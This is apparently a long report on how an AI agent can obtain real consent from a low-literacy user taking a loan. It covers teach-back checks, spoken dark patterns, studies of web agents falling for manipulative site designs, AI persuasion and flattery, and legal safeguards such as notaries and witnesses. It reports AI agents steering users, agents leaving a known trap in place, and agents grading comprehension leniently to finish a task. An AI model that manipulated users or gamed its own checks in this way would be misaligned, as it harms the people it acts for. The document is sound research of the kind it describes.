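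In *Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders*, the researchers presume that adults have the capacity to consent, and assess it formally only if a patient has a known intellectual disability or if doubts arise during the consent process. An agent should start from the same presumption and leave formal assessment to people trained for it. If a user cannot remember the conversation she has just had, or keeps reversing her choice without giving a reason, the agent should not sign anything until a person has looked into it.

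### A procedure for an agent

For a decision that could do serious harm, the check could go like this.

1. The agent picks the two or three facts most likely to change the user's decision. It turns each into an open question about a consequence, such as "What happens if you can't pay on time?"
2. It tells the user that it is checking its own explanation, then asks the first question without hinting at the answer.
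3. If the answer is wrong, it corrects that point in different words and asks about a new case.
4. After three failed attempts at the same point, it stops and leaves the action undone. Ahalt's study had this limit, and so does the trial protocol *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*.

The agent should avoid yes-or-no questions because too many users who have not understood will pass them. Suppose 100 users hear about the loan and 60 of them understand the renewals. If the agent asks whether they understand, all 100 say yes. If it asks a yes-or-no question about the loan, about 20 of the 40 who don't understand guess correctly. If it asks an open question, only 4 of those 40 get it right by luck, but 5 of the 60 who do understand fail because they word their answer badly or the agent mishears them. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold for most realistic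 ones.

| Check | Understood and passed | Did not understand but passed | Passes that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you understand?" | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| One yes-or-no question | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| One open question | 55 | 4 | 7% |

The middle row overstates how well yes-or-no questions work. If the right answer is always "yes", a polite user who agrees with everything will pass them all. The five users who wrongly fail the open question lose little, because the agent asks them again.

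What counts as a pass should depend on what the user could lose.

| Action | Questions | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Send an order she has just dictated | None | She confirms the order |
| Pay 15 dollars for goods she can return | One | She has the right idea, even if a detail is off |
| Borrow 200 dollars | Two or three | She gets every point right, including one on a case the agent has not worked out for her |
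| Pledge her stall as security for a loan | Three, and again the next day | She gets every point right both times |

The agent should judge an answer by whether it shows that the user understands the idea, not by its wording. If the correct total is 260 dollars and the trader says "about 250", she knows that the debt grows, and the agent can supply the exact figure. If she says 220, she has left the renewals out.

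### The trader answers

Suppose a customer walks up just as the agent starts explaining the renewals, so the trader hears only the first sentence. When she comes back to the phone, the agent says it wants to make sure it explained the loan properly. It asks her what would happen if trade were slow and she could not pay on day 30. She says she would pay the 220 dollars a week or two late.

Her guess is reasonable, and her suppliers may well work that way. The agent tells her that it had not made this part clear. After day 30, the lender adds 20 dollars without asking her, so she would owe 240, and it does the same again every 30 days, up to three times. Then the agent picks a date it has not mentioned before and asks, "Suppose you pay nothing until day 70. How much would you owe?" She counts 220 at first, 240 after the first renewal and 260 after the second, and answers "260."

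The agent then asks how she could keep the debt at 220. "Pay by day 30," she says. She has passed the check, but answering correctly does not give the agent permission to take out the loan. The agent reminds her that it has signed nothing and waits. She thinks about last month's sales and asks it to find out whether she can borrow 100 dollars instead.

If the agent had asked, "Do you understand that the loan renews?", she would probably have said yes and then borrowed the 200.

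### Time, embarrassment and parroting

In Fink's trial, repeating the key points added 2.6 minutes to each consent discussion. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality argues in *Tool: Teach-Back* that misunderstandings waste more time later. That is often true of medicines, but whether the check saves time overall depends on how many misunderstandings it catches.

The earlier invented figures for the trader's loan give a rough estimate of when teach-back is worthwhile. With a Hausa explanation, she had a 60% chance of noticing a problem with the contract and an expected loss of 4.80 dollars. If teach-back raised her chance to 90%, the expected loss would fall to 1.20 dollars, which would be well worth a minute or two of questions. If it raised her chance by only 3 points, about as much as scores rose in Fink's trial, it would save her 36 cents, less than the 50 cents an interruption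 costs her. The larger gain seems more likely for someone who cannot read the contract at all, but no trial has measured it. For a calendar entry, the check would waste time on either assumption.

Teach-back can also make people feel stupid. One of the doctors in *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* worries that "Tell me what I just told you" sounds condescending. The usual remedy is to put the burden on the explainer, as the trader's agent did. The surgical patients did not seem to mind teach-back. *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014) found that 90% of those who had to repeat the key points strongly agreed they were satisfied with the consent process, compared with 87% of the others. But these patients were mostly men around sixty who read at high-school level, and they answered right after the conversation.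 A woman who has hidden for years that she cannot read may feel differently, especially if her customers can hear her answers. The agent should ask whether she wants to do the teach-back now or later.

Awkwardness and lack of time also discourage doctors from using teach-back. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a survey in which only 17% of hospital residents said they routinely used the method when discharging patients. An agent doesn't have the same time pressure, so it can at least ask users every time to explain what they are authorizing.

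Some people can repeat an explanation without understanding it. The trader could say back "it can renew three times" without knowing what that would cost her. The question about day 70 is harder to answer by rote because the agent had never told her the answer. In medicine, a nurse can check understanding in a similar way by watching a parent draw the dose into a syringe.

### Who marks the answers

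An agent working to finish its task has an incentive to treat a vague answer as correct. People do this too. In Morony's trial, the nurses rated how well each caller had understood. After their training, their odds of giving the top rating were 2.6 times as high as before, but the callers were no more likely to say they had enough information. The nurses were not paid on commission, so perhaps they assumed that a better conversation had produced a better-informed caller.

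A separate model should therefore mark the trader's answers. Before she speaks, it would write down the correct answers from the contract, and it would then compare them with a transcript of what she said. It would not be shown the agent's opinion of her answers or what the developer stands to earn. If it could not tell whether an answer was right, she would get another question rather than a pass. The transcript should include the agent's questions, because a question like "You know you'd owe 260, right?" gives away the answer, and a user who doesn't understand the contract could pass by agreeing.

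The marker must not take its answers from the agent's summary, or a trader who repeated one of the agent's own mistakes would pass.

### Asking everyone

Checking only the users who seem likely to have trouble is unreliable, because they are hard to pick out. Coleman stresses that low health literacy is usually hidden. In Morony's trial, 127 callers said that they often or always needed help reading material from a doctor or pharmacy. Of these, 61% had been to university, compared with 64% of all callers, so a university education barely predicted who needed help. About half of the 127 spoke another language at home.

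Guessing can also underestimate what users understand. In Ahalt's group of older jail inmates, 46% got all nine questions about a consent form right at the first attempt, though many people would expect them to do badly. An agent that guessed from a user's accent, neighbourhood or race would insult many people who had understood and fail to notice many who had not.

The agent should therefore decide whether to ask based on the stakes, and how long to continue the check based on the user's answers. An accountant taking out the same loan as the trader can answer the first question in five seconds. If the trader wants the same loan again next month, the agent needs to ask only about what has changed. For example, if the new contract lets the lender renew six times instead of three, the agent should ask her how much she could now end up owing.

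## Asking without steering the answer

The trader could answer every question about the loan correctly and still borrow only because of how the agent asked her. The agent might have asked again after she said no twice, or reminded her how empty her stall would look on market day. Beauchamp and Faden also require that she be substantially free of control by others, and explaining the loan better does not help meet that condition.

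A dark pattern is a design that leads people to choices they would not otherwise make, to the designer's benefit. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer protection networks, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it covered. An agent can use dark patterns on its user, or be steered by them on a website while acting for her.

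### Seven dark patterns on a screen and in speech

Most research on dark patterns concerns buttons and pop-ups, but the ones that matter most for approvals all have spoken equivalents.

| Dark pattern | On a screen | Spoken by the trader's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A box for insurance is already ticked | "I'll sign in a minute unless you stop me." |
| False hierarchy | "Accept" is bright green and "Reject" is pale grey | "Shall I get you the 200 dollars?", with no mention that she can refuse |
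| Shaming | The button for refusing reads "I don't care about protecting my data" | "So you'd rather face your customers with an empty stall?" |
| Urgency | A countdown runs beside an offer that will not expire | "I need an answer now", about an offer that is open until tomorrow |
| Repeated asking | A pop-up returns after each refusal | The agent asks at noon, at two and again at four |
| Hidden costs | The price is at the bottom in small grey print | "It's only 20 dollars", with nothing about the renewals |
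| Hard exit | Joining takes one click and cancelling takes six pages | A yes ends the call, but a no leads to three more questions |

Steering can be harder to resist when the request is spoken. Someone looking at a screen can search for a faint decline button, but a listener knows only the options she hears. An agent can also pressure her with its tone of voice, which a transcript doesn't record.

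Some of these sentences would be fine if they were true and she needed to know them. For example, if the offer really closes at six, the agent should tell her.

### Who falls for them

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) describes two experiments on American adults. In the first, people answered survey questions about privacy. The researchers then told them that they seemed unusually concerned about it, and that a partner company had signed them up for a data protection plan that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. A control group could accept or decline.

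A second group saw a mild dark pattern. Its first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options". Anyone who chose "Other options" had to say either that they did not wish to protect their data or that, on reflection, they would like the plan. A third group saw the same two screens, but people who still refused had to wait through up to three more, each with a ten-second countdown. A last prompt asked them to confirm that they were refusing, and choosing "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

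| Version | Accepted the plan | Expressed anger | Left the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Mild | 26% | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 12.8% | 11.1% |

If we count everyone who left as refusing, acceptance was 25% in the mild group and 37% in the aggressive one. The mild version is more worrying for an agent's designer because it more than doubled acceptance and annoyed so few people that complaints would not have revealed it.

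The second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested the patterns separately. One was a double negative: "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of the people who saw it said yes and were signed up, but only half of those knew they had accepted anything. Hiding the price in small print left people in a better mood than stating it openly. Raising the price from $8.99 to $38.99 a month lowered acceptance only from 19.8% to 17.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

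Education made a difference in both experiments. In the first, less educated people were more likely to accept when they saw a dark pattern. After adjustment for income and other characteristics, this held only for the mild dark pattern.

| Education | Accepted without a dark pattern | Accepted with one | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 points |
| Some college | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 points |
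| Bachelor's degree or more | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 points |

The least educated people accepted least often in both columns, but the dark patterns removed much of their resistance.

Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, found no such difference in Britain. They asked people to review the website of BeanStocks, an invented investment service, and analysed 2,252 responses. A pop-up then offered each person the chance to invest at least £10. The neutral version had a green button to proceed and a red one to reject. One group saw the reject button in pale grey, another had to get through two screens with no way to decline, and a third saw shaming language.

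All three changes raised acceptance, and the size of the increase did not detectably vary with income or education. Older people were somewhat more susceptible to the pale button and the shaming and somewhat less susceptible to the missing exit, but the estimates for the oldest participants were very uncertain.

The two experiments differ in what participants thought they were risking. Luguri and Strahilevitz told participants that they were already enrolled and would be billed later, perhaps by post. Zac and colleagues had participants opt in and told them that a payment page would follow. Zac and colleagues argue that Luguri and Strahilevitz's American participants may not have felt they were spending money, which would explain why a fourfold price rise hardly mattered. That is a fair criticism, but it does not explain why education mattered in only one of the experiments.

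The British result may be too imprecise to contradict the American one. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, the effect of dark patterns on people who left school at 16 could have been anywhere from 13 points smaller to 12 points larger than the effect on university graduates. The 6.4-point gap between the top and bottom rows of the American table is well within that range.

Even the American graduates accepted more often with a dark pattern, and neither experiment supports a law or design that protects only people with little schooling. The sensible policy is to keep dark patterns out of every approval prompt, then check separately whether the least educated users are still easier to push. Everyone in these experiments could complete an online survey. No one has yet measured how strongly the same tactics would work on someone like the trader, who depends on the agent to tell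 her what her options are.

### What a payment page prevents

People who accepted the BeanStocks offer went on to a payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. The experiment ended there, before anyone finished entering card details or paid. The page was the same for everyone and contained no dark pattern.

| Version of the offer | Accepted the offer | Chose an amount to pay |
|---|---|---|
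| Neutral | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Pale reject button | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| No way to decline at first | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Shaming | 55.4% | 11.3% |

Zac and colleagues conclude that the extra step weakens dark patterns, and in percentage points it does. The pale button led 21.7 more people per 100 to accept, but only 7.2 more to choose an amount. It was the only dark pattern that clearly increased the number who chose an amount by more than chance. The evidence that shaming did so was weak, and there was no evidence that the missing exit did.

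Still, the pale button nearly doubled the share who were ready to pay. At the payment page, 84% of the people who had accepted the neutral offer dropped out, as did 79% of those who had accepted with the pale button. The page seems to have put off most people in both groups, rather than helping those steered by the design to notice the steering.

An agent that holds the user's card removes even this protection, because approving is her last step before she is charged. If accepting had completed the purchase, the pale button would have produced about 217 extra sales per 1,000 people instead of 72. That is an upper limit, since people would presumably be more careful if they knew one click would charge them.

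After the user agrees to an offer, an agent can restore the second step by stating the exact sum, naming the account it will take the money from, and waiting for a separate answer. This would be tiresome for bus fares, but it suits a loan, a subscription or a first payment to a stranger. The second question should not mention the first answer, because "You've already said yes, so shall I pay?" pressures the user to agree.

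### When the agent steers its user

Conversation allows forms of steering that a button does not, such as praise, a show of expertise or a helpful-sounding product tip. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice them. Thirty-four regular chatbot users, all aged 18 to 29, saw eleven pairs of replies, each with one reply that contained a dark pattern and one that did not. They were then asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive.

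| Dark pattern in the reply | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Recommending particular brands unasked | 31 of 34 |
| Posing as a licensed professional | 29 of 34 |
| Padding the conversation | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 |

On average, participants noticed about 7.5 of the 11. They would probably notice fewer in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to look for manipulation or shows them a neutral reply for comparison. Some liked the replies, including one participant who found it heart-warming when a chatbot praised a user for giving up medication. Training on users' ratings can teach a model to flatter even if nobody intends it.

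Argument may influence people more than flattery does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13.

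The AI also raised more real money than professional canvassers did. People talked to either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy, and people could hardly tell which ones were false. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue.

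An agent seeking approval should therefore keep its request short and leave out arguments for saying yes unless the user asks for them. A voice agent speaks at about human speed, so it probably lacks most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. It would still be persuasive, since the slowed-down AI persuaded as well as the coached debaters.

A user's own agent also knows a lot about her, but the evidence is mixed on whether this makes it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to people's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and a larger one in which personalization added little and most of the persuasive effect came from factual detail.

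Persuasion fades with time. In Hackenburg's follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A borrower whose enthusiasm fades that quickly still owes the money, so an agent needs to take the most care in the conversation just before the user agrees.

### When a website steers the agent

A website's design can lead an agent to a bad result for its user, even if the agent never pressures her. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built imitation shopping, video and social media sites, each containing one of 16 dark patterns. They tested six agents, of which four used general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and two were agents that OpenAI and Anthropic had built to operate computers.

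Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each avoided 10 of the 16 patterns, often by luck, because they tended to take the first or cheapest option and it happened not to be the trap. Sometimes they identified a problem and carried on. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's information but left it ticked because unticking it was not part of the task.

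OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other 5. Tang and colleagues then gave 22 people the same tasks. Each person did eight alone and supervised recordings of Operator doing the other eight, where they could pause it or reject its actions. The table gives the share of people who avoided each pattern, with unweighted averages across patterns.

| Dark pattern | People alone | People supervising Operator | Operator alone |
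|---|---|---|---|
| Bad default | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Trick question | 45% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
| Average of the other eleven | 90% | 98% | Avoided all |
| Average of all sixteen | 72% | 85% | |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that it helped in 10, made no difference in 4 and did harm in 2. Each percentage is based on about eleven people, so individual results are not very reliable.

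Supervisors did almost perfectly on the eleven patterns that Operator could handle without them, but averaged 54% on the five that required a person's judgement. That was better than the 33% they managed alone. Still, users were often deceived when the agent passed them a deceptive page, even though they were fluent in English and nearly all had degrees.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing nothing wrong in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. One participant never saw the alternatives, because the agent had already clicked on a product. Much of the improvement came from people who stopped the whole task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they had not spotted the dark pattern.

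For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added dark patterns to 55 real websites and tested 29 people and five agents, including one running GPT-5. Both people and agents avoided pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. They avoided false hierarchy and shaming more than 85% of the time, which is surprising given the effect of one grey button in the BeanStocks experiment. The most likely reason is that the people in *SusBench* had specific errands, such as buying a certain jacket, so an extra offer was plainly not part of the task. The BeanStocks reviewers had not come to invest and had no plan to compare the offer with. An agent could therefore ask the user what she wants before showing her anything.

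Guo and colleagues also had to deal with an OpenAI agent that kept asking for confirmation. As a practical fix for the benchmark, they had another model answer for the user and say yes to every request for permission, as a tired user might.

Ersoy and colleagues tested six web agents on imitation sites. When a site contained a single dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. In the main test, all six agents ran on GPT-4o.

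| Agent | Tasks completed without dark patterns | Caught by a single dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| DoBrowser | 73.1% | 46.2% |
| Skyvern | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| WebArena | 30.8% | 14.9% |

Many of the weaker agents avoided the trap only because they got stuck before reaching it or gave up when a pop-up blocked the way. Warnings in the agents' instructions helped, but even step-by-step advice on avoiding a particular pattern cut the rate at which agents fell for it by only about 32% on average.

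All the models in these three studies were released in 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Newer models may recognize more dark patterns, but they also finish more tasks, so they reach more checkout pages with access to the user's card.

To prevent some of the damage, the agent should decline anything a website has pre-selected unless the user asked for it. Before paying, it should compare the final order with her instructions line by line. If the lender's page adds 12 dollars of insurance to the trader's loan, the agent can remove it without asking her. But if the lender requires the insurance, the agent has to tell her, because the loan now costs more than the one they discussed.

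### What the law forbids

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general ban. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It protects every user, which fits the British results. But it applies only to platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and an agent on the trader's phone may not count as one. It also leaves out practices that EU consumer and data protection law already covers.

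The EU's AI Act applies to the agent itself. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions. Article 5(1)(b) bans those that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That could include poverty, but might not include being unable to understand the language of a contract. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Renewal fees of 60 dollars might not qualify, even if thousands of traders paid them. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to address dark patterns more broadly.

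American enforcement has concentrated on subscriptions. In 2021 the FTC said cancelling must be at least as easy as signing up. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

California's privacy law goes further in one respect, providing that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent" (quoted in Strahilevitz). The rule covers personal data, not loans, but it would be a good one for agents in general. Under it, an agent that shamed the trader into saying yes would have no authorization, even with a clear recording of her answer. The law also does not require fraud, which matters because shaming, nagging and obstruction can all work without false statements.

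### Testing whether a request is neutral

Strahilevitz proposes a symmetry principle that a designer can apply without knowing what anyone is thinking. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when people decline, it must also ask when they accept. If it mentions how many customers said yes, it must give equal prominence to how many said no. Facts that count against the offer must be as easy to see as facts in its favour.

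For an agent, this suggests several checks.

- Swap the order of the options. Half of the users hear "borrow" first and half hear "leave it" first. The two groups should choose alike.
- Count the steps. Refusing should take no more words, questions or time than accepting.
- Change who pays the developer. The agent gets the same offer twice, once with a commission and once without. Apart from disclosing the commission, it should describe the offer the same way.
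- Ask again later. The next day, someone asks users what they agreed to. People who do not know they agreed to anything, like half of those caught by the double negative, never gave an authorization.

The first check needs many users. If 60% borrow when they hear that option first and 52% when they hear it second, the order has changed the outcome for at least 8 people in 100. A developer would need about 600 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. With 50 in each, the developer would probably miss it and might wrongly conclude that the wording was neutral.

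Perfect symmetry between the options would sometimes be a mistake. Silence has to count as no, because a user who hasn't answered hasn't authorized anything. An extra question before borrowing is also reasonable when the user loses nothing by refusing and borrowing is hard to undo. Strahilevitz similarly allows designers to make an option harder to reach if very few people would want it.

A harder objection is that a neutral agent may be useless, because the trader may want advice and an agent that only recites two options gives her none. Telling her "The cooperative charges half as much" will influence her, but by giving her a reason she can weigh and reject. Zac and colleagues separate dark patterns from helpful nudges by their purpose and by who mainly benefits. In practice, an agent can apply a version of that test by checking whether it could tell her why it chose its words. It could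 say "I mentioned the cooperative because it would save you 10 dollars," but it would fail the test if its reason were "I mentioned your empty stall because people borrow more when they are worried."

### The trader's loan, asked two ways

This request steers her, although it gives every important figure correctly:

> Good news, I've got your 200 dollars ready! You'd pay back just 220 in 30 days, which I'm sure you'll manage. It could go up to 280, but only if you let it renew three times. I can't promise they'll hold the offer, and you don't want an empty stall on market day. Shall I go ahead?

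She could pass a comprehension check after hearing the agent's wording. But "ready" makes the loan sound like something she already has, and "I'm sure you'll manage" plays down the renewals just before the agent mentions them. "Let it renew" suggests that she would have to act, although the lender renews the loan automatically. The remark about the offer is literally true of almost any offer, but it creates urgency about one that stays open until tomorrow. Mentioning the empty stall shames her, and the final question names only one option.

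A neutral request could go like this:

> I found a loan of 200 dollars. If you repay it within 30 days, you owe 220. If you don't, it renews by itself, and you could owe up to 280. The offer is open until tomorrow evening. You can say "borrow" or "leave it", or ask me to keep looking. If you say nothing, I won't sign.

The agent should use two answers that sound quite different in Hausa. "Borrow" and "don't borrow" would be a poor pair on a bad phone line, because losing one syllable would make a refusal sound like agreement to borrow.

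If she says "leave it", the agent confirms that it has signed nothing and drops the subject. It can bring up the loan again if she asks or the terms improve, but not just because an hour has passed. If she asks what it would do in her place, it can answer from her own figures: "You could repay by day 30 with last month's sales, but not with the previous month's."

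## Bringing in someone who can check

Everything the trader knows about the English contract comes from the agent that will sign it. The agent can explain the loan, test her understanding and avoid pressuring her, but if it has misread a clause, she will misunderstand it too. Someone else has to read the contract to catch that mistake. The law has dealt with signers in her position for centuries.

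### A deed read falsely

At first, English law helped such signers only after they had signed. Under *Thoroughgood's case*, from the early 1580s, a deed did not bind an illiterate signer if someone, whether the other party or a stranger, had read it to him falsely. But it did bind him if he signed without asking anyone to read it to him.

Lawyers call this defence *non est factum*, Latin for "not my deed". *Not My Doctrine?* (Connell, 2016) explains that it is unusual because it depends only on the signer. A signer who pleads misrepresentation or undue influence, by contrast, generally has to show that the other party was responsible for the wrong or should have known of it. If a plea of *non est factum* succeeds, the document is void, and even people who relied on it in good faith cannot enforce it.

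Courts have narrowed the defence to protect those people. Under the leading case, *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1971), the document must be fundamentally different from what the signer thought it was. The defence is mainly for people who cannot read or understand the document without help, and they must prove that they were not careless. In *Norwich and Peterborough Building Society v Stead* (1993), the court required even illiterate signers to prove this, although it judged their care by their circumstances.

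The plea still succeeds occasionally. Estates Gazette reports a case in which a man who did not understand English relied on the people present when he signed a property transfer. The court found that he had been careful enough for someone in his position.

The trader would probably lose if the agent told her she would owe 220 dollars and the contract allowed 280, because she believed she was taking a loan and she got one, on worse terms. She would have a better case if she had thought she was confirming an order for cloth but the document pledged her stall. Even then she would have to go to court, and the agent, not she, accepted the contract.

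### The witness

Other institutions require the check before the signature. ICH, the international council that sets standards for drug trials, requires an impartial witness whenever a participant cannot read. Under its current guideline, E6(R3), the witness attends the entire consent discussion, in person or remotely. Someone reads the form to the participant and explains it. The participant agrees aloud and, if able, signs. The witness then signs to attest that the explanation was accurate, that the participant apparently understood it, and that consent was freely given.

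According to the definition in ACRP's *Impartial Witness*, the witness also reads the form, and so can compare the explanation with the text and notice if the doctor skips a paragraph. But the witness's signature also covers things that someone with no medical training cannot easily judge, such as whether the doctor described a risk correctly or whether a nod meant understanding.

Swiss law on wills has witnesses confirm things closer to what they can observe. Under Article 502 of the Civil Code, as printed by droit-bilingue.ch, if the person making the will does not read it, an official reads it aloud. The witnesses confirm that they heard the reading and attest to how capable the person seemed.

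An impartial witness may have little independence in practice. EUPATI's *Impartial Witness*, a glossary entry for patients, allows the witness to be a relative or a member of staff who does not work on the research. A nurse from the same ward may have no part in the trial and still hesitate to contradict the doctor who runs it.

### The notary

In Germany, a notary is a trained lawyer whom the state appoints to oversee important transactions. According to the German Federal Chamber of Notaries, the law requires one for land sales, mortgages, marital property agreements and the founding of certain companies.

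Section 17 of the German Notarization Act requires the notary to find out what the parties want, clarify the facts, explain the legal effect of the deal and record their declarations clearly. The notary must also make sure that inexperienced parties are not disadvantaged. FIMPortal's *Notarisation by a notary public*, an official description of the service, outlines the meeting. The notary checks the parties' identity and legal capacity, advises them, and reads the record aloud. The parties approve and sign it, and the notary signs last.

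Reading aloud would achieve little without the explanation. In *Beurkundungsgesetz, Dienstordnung und Richtlinienempfehlungen der BNotK*, a commentary on the Act, Lerch (2016) stresses that the notary must explain the deal in person, even if nobody asks. The notary must also explain any legal term the parties seem to misunderstand. A party who does not know enough German should have an interpreter and may demand a written translation.

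The notary is neutral, and Bender (2024) argues in *Judge Without Lawsuit* that this saves money because the parties can share one adviser instead of hiring two lawyers. The notaries' international union sponsored the book, which says little about what a neutral adviser leaves out. A notary would explain the loan's renewals to the trader, but would probably not tell her that the cooperative charges half as much.

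Notaries have also failed badly. Forschungsstelle Anwalts- und Notarrecht's *Verbraucherschutz durch Notarinnen und Notare* (2013) describes a scandal over "midnight notaries". Sellers of nearly worthless flats rushed buyers to notaries the sellers had chosen, sometimes in the middle of the night, and the notaries recorded the purchases without properly advising the buyers. The notaries may have completed every formal step, but the buyers had no time to think and nobody else to ask.

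German lawmakers responded with stricter rules for consumer contracts. The notary must now press for the consumer to appear in person or send someone they trust, but usually need not refuse the deal if neither is possible. For land purchases, the notary should normally supply the text two weeks in advance. A notary who breaks these rules may have to pay damages, and can lose office for repeated, gross violations. The contract remains valid, so the buyer keeps the flat and has to sue.

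### The solicitor

English law deals with a different danger, that the person explaining the document may benefit from it. Suppose a husband needs a business loan and the bank wants his wife to guarantee it with the family home. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set out what a bank should do to be sure it can enforce the guarantee.

1. The bank writes to the wife directly. It tells her that a solicitor must explain the documents to her, and that afterwards she will not be able to dispute that they bind her.
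2. She chooses the solicitor.
3. The bank sends the solicitor the husband's current debts and the purpose, amount and terms of the new loan.
4. The solicitor meets her face to face, without her husband. She hears how much she could owe, that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, and that the choice is hers alone.
5. If she agrees, the solicitor confirms to the bank in writing that this has happened. If she would rather have a lower limit on the guarantee, the solicitor can negotiate one.

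A solicitor who does not get the financial information must withhold the confirmation. The Law Society's guide for solicitors, *Undue influence*, adds that they need the expertise to interpret that information.

The solicitor advises the wife but does not decide for her, so she may go ahead with a guarantee that the solicitor thinks foolish. The solicitor should refuse to act further only if someone is very obviously doing her a grievous wrong.

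The bank must take these steps for every guarantee in which the guarantor and borrower have a non-commercial relationship, so it does not have to judge whether this particular wife trusts her husband too much. An agent could follow a similar rule by bringing in a checker for every secured loan in a language the user does not read, without guessing how vulnerable she is.

The wives' lawyers told the court that the legal advice was often a charade, and Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment, found its quality disturbing in some of the cases. He still allowed one solicitor to advise the wife and act for the husband, because a separate one would cost more. A wife who is badly advised can sue the solicitor, but the bank can normally still enforce the guarantee. An agent's developer could misuse a checker in the same way, by collecting certificates that make it harder for users to complain.

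A recent case involved Catherine Waller-Edwards, who had a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000 and savings of £150,000 when she began a relationship with a builder. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building, and in 2013 the couple remortgaged it. The same solicitor acted for her, for him and for the bank. She ended up without savings, in a house with a large mortgage whose terms did not allow her to live there.

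In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc*, Simler (2025) held for the UK Supreme Court that a bank must follow the *Etridge* steps whenever more than a trivial part of a couple's loan pays one partner's own debts. In that case, about a tenth of the new loan paid off the car loan and credit card of one partner, a builder. Simler also accepted that the steps reduce the risk of undue influence but do not remove it.

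### Interpreters, relatives and shopkeepers

Hospitals offer better evidence on whether helpers work, because they use interpreters every day. Lee, Pérez-Stable and colleagues studied a hospital that put an interpreter telephone at every bedside (*Increased Access to Professional Interpreters in the Hospital Improves Informed Consent for Patients with Limited English Proficiency*, 2017). The share of patients with limited English who gave adequately informed consent rose from 29% to 54%. This is a large increase, though the measure relied on patients' own reports of what they had understood, which tend to be too generous, and the study compared patients before and after the change instead of assigning them at random.

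Having an interpreter available may not be enough. In *The Impact of Language Barriers on Documentation of Informed Consent* (2007), Schenker and colleagues examined patients' charts at a hospital with interpreters on site. They found full documentation of consent for 53% of English speakers but only 28% of patients with limited English.

Untrained helpers do much worse than professionals. *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores and colleagues, 2012) analysed 57 emergency visits by Spanish-speaking families with children, counting the interpretation errors and judging which ones could have affected the child's care.

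| Who interpreted | Share of errors that could have affected care |
|---|---|
| Professional interpreter | 12% |
| Untrained person, such as a relative or staff member | 22% |
| Nobody | 20% |

By this measure, using an untrained interpreter was no better than having no interpreter. Among professional interpreters, training mattered more than years of experience, and the share was only 2% for those with at least 100 hours of training.

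A relative may also have a reason to slant the translation. If the trader's brother hopes to borrow half the money, he may describe the renewals as a formality. He could still help, because he knows her business and she may find it easier to ask him questions, but he should not be the only person who reads the contract.

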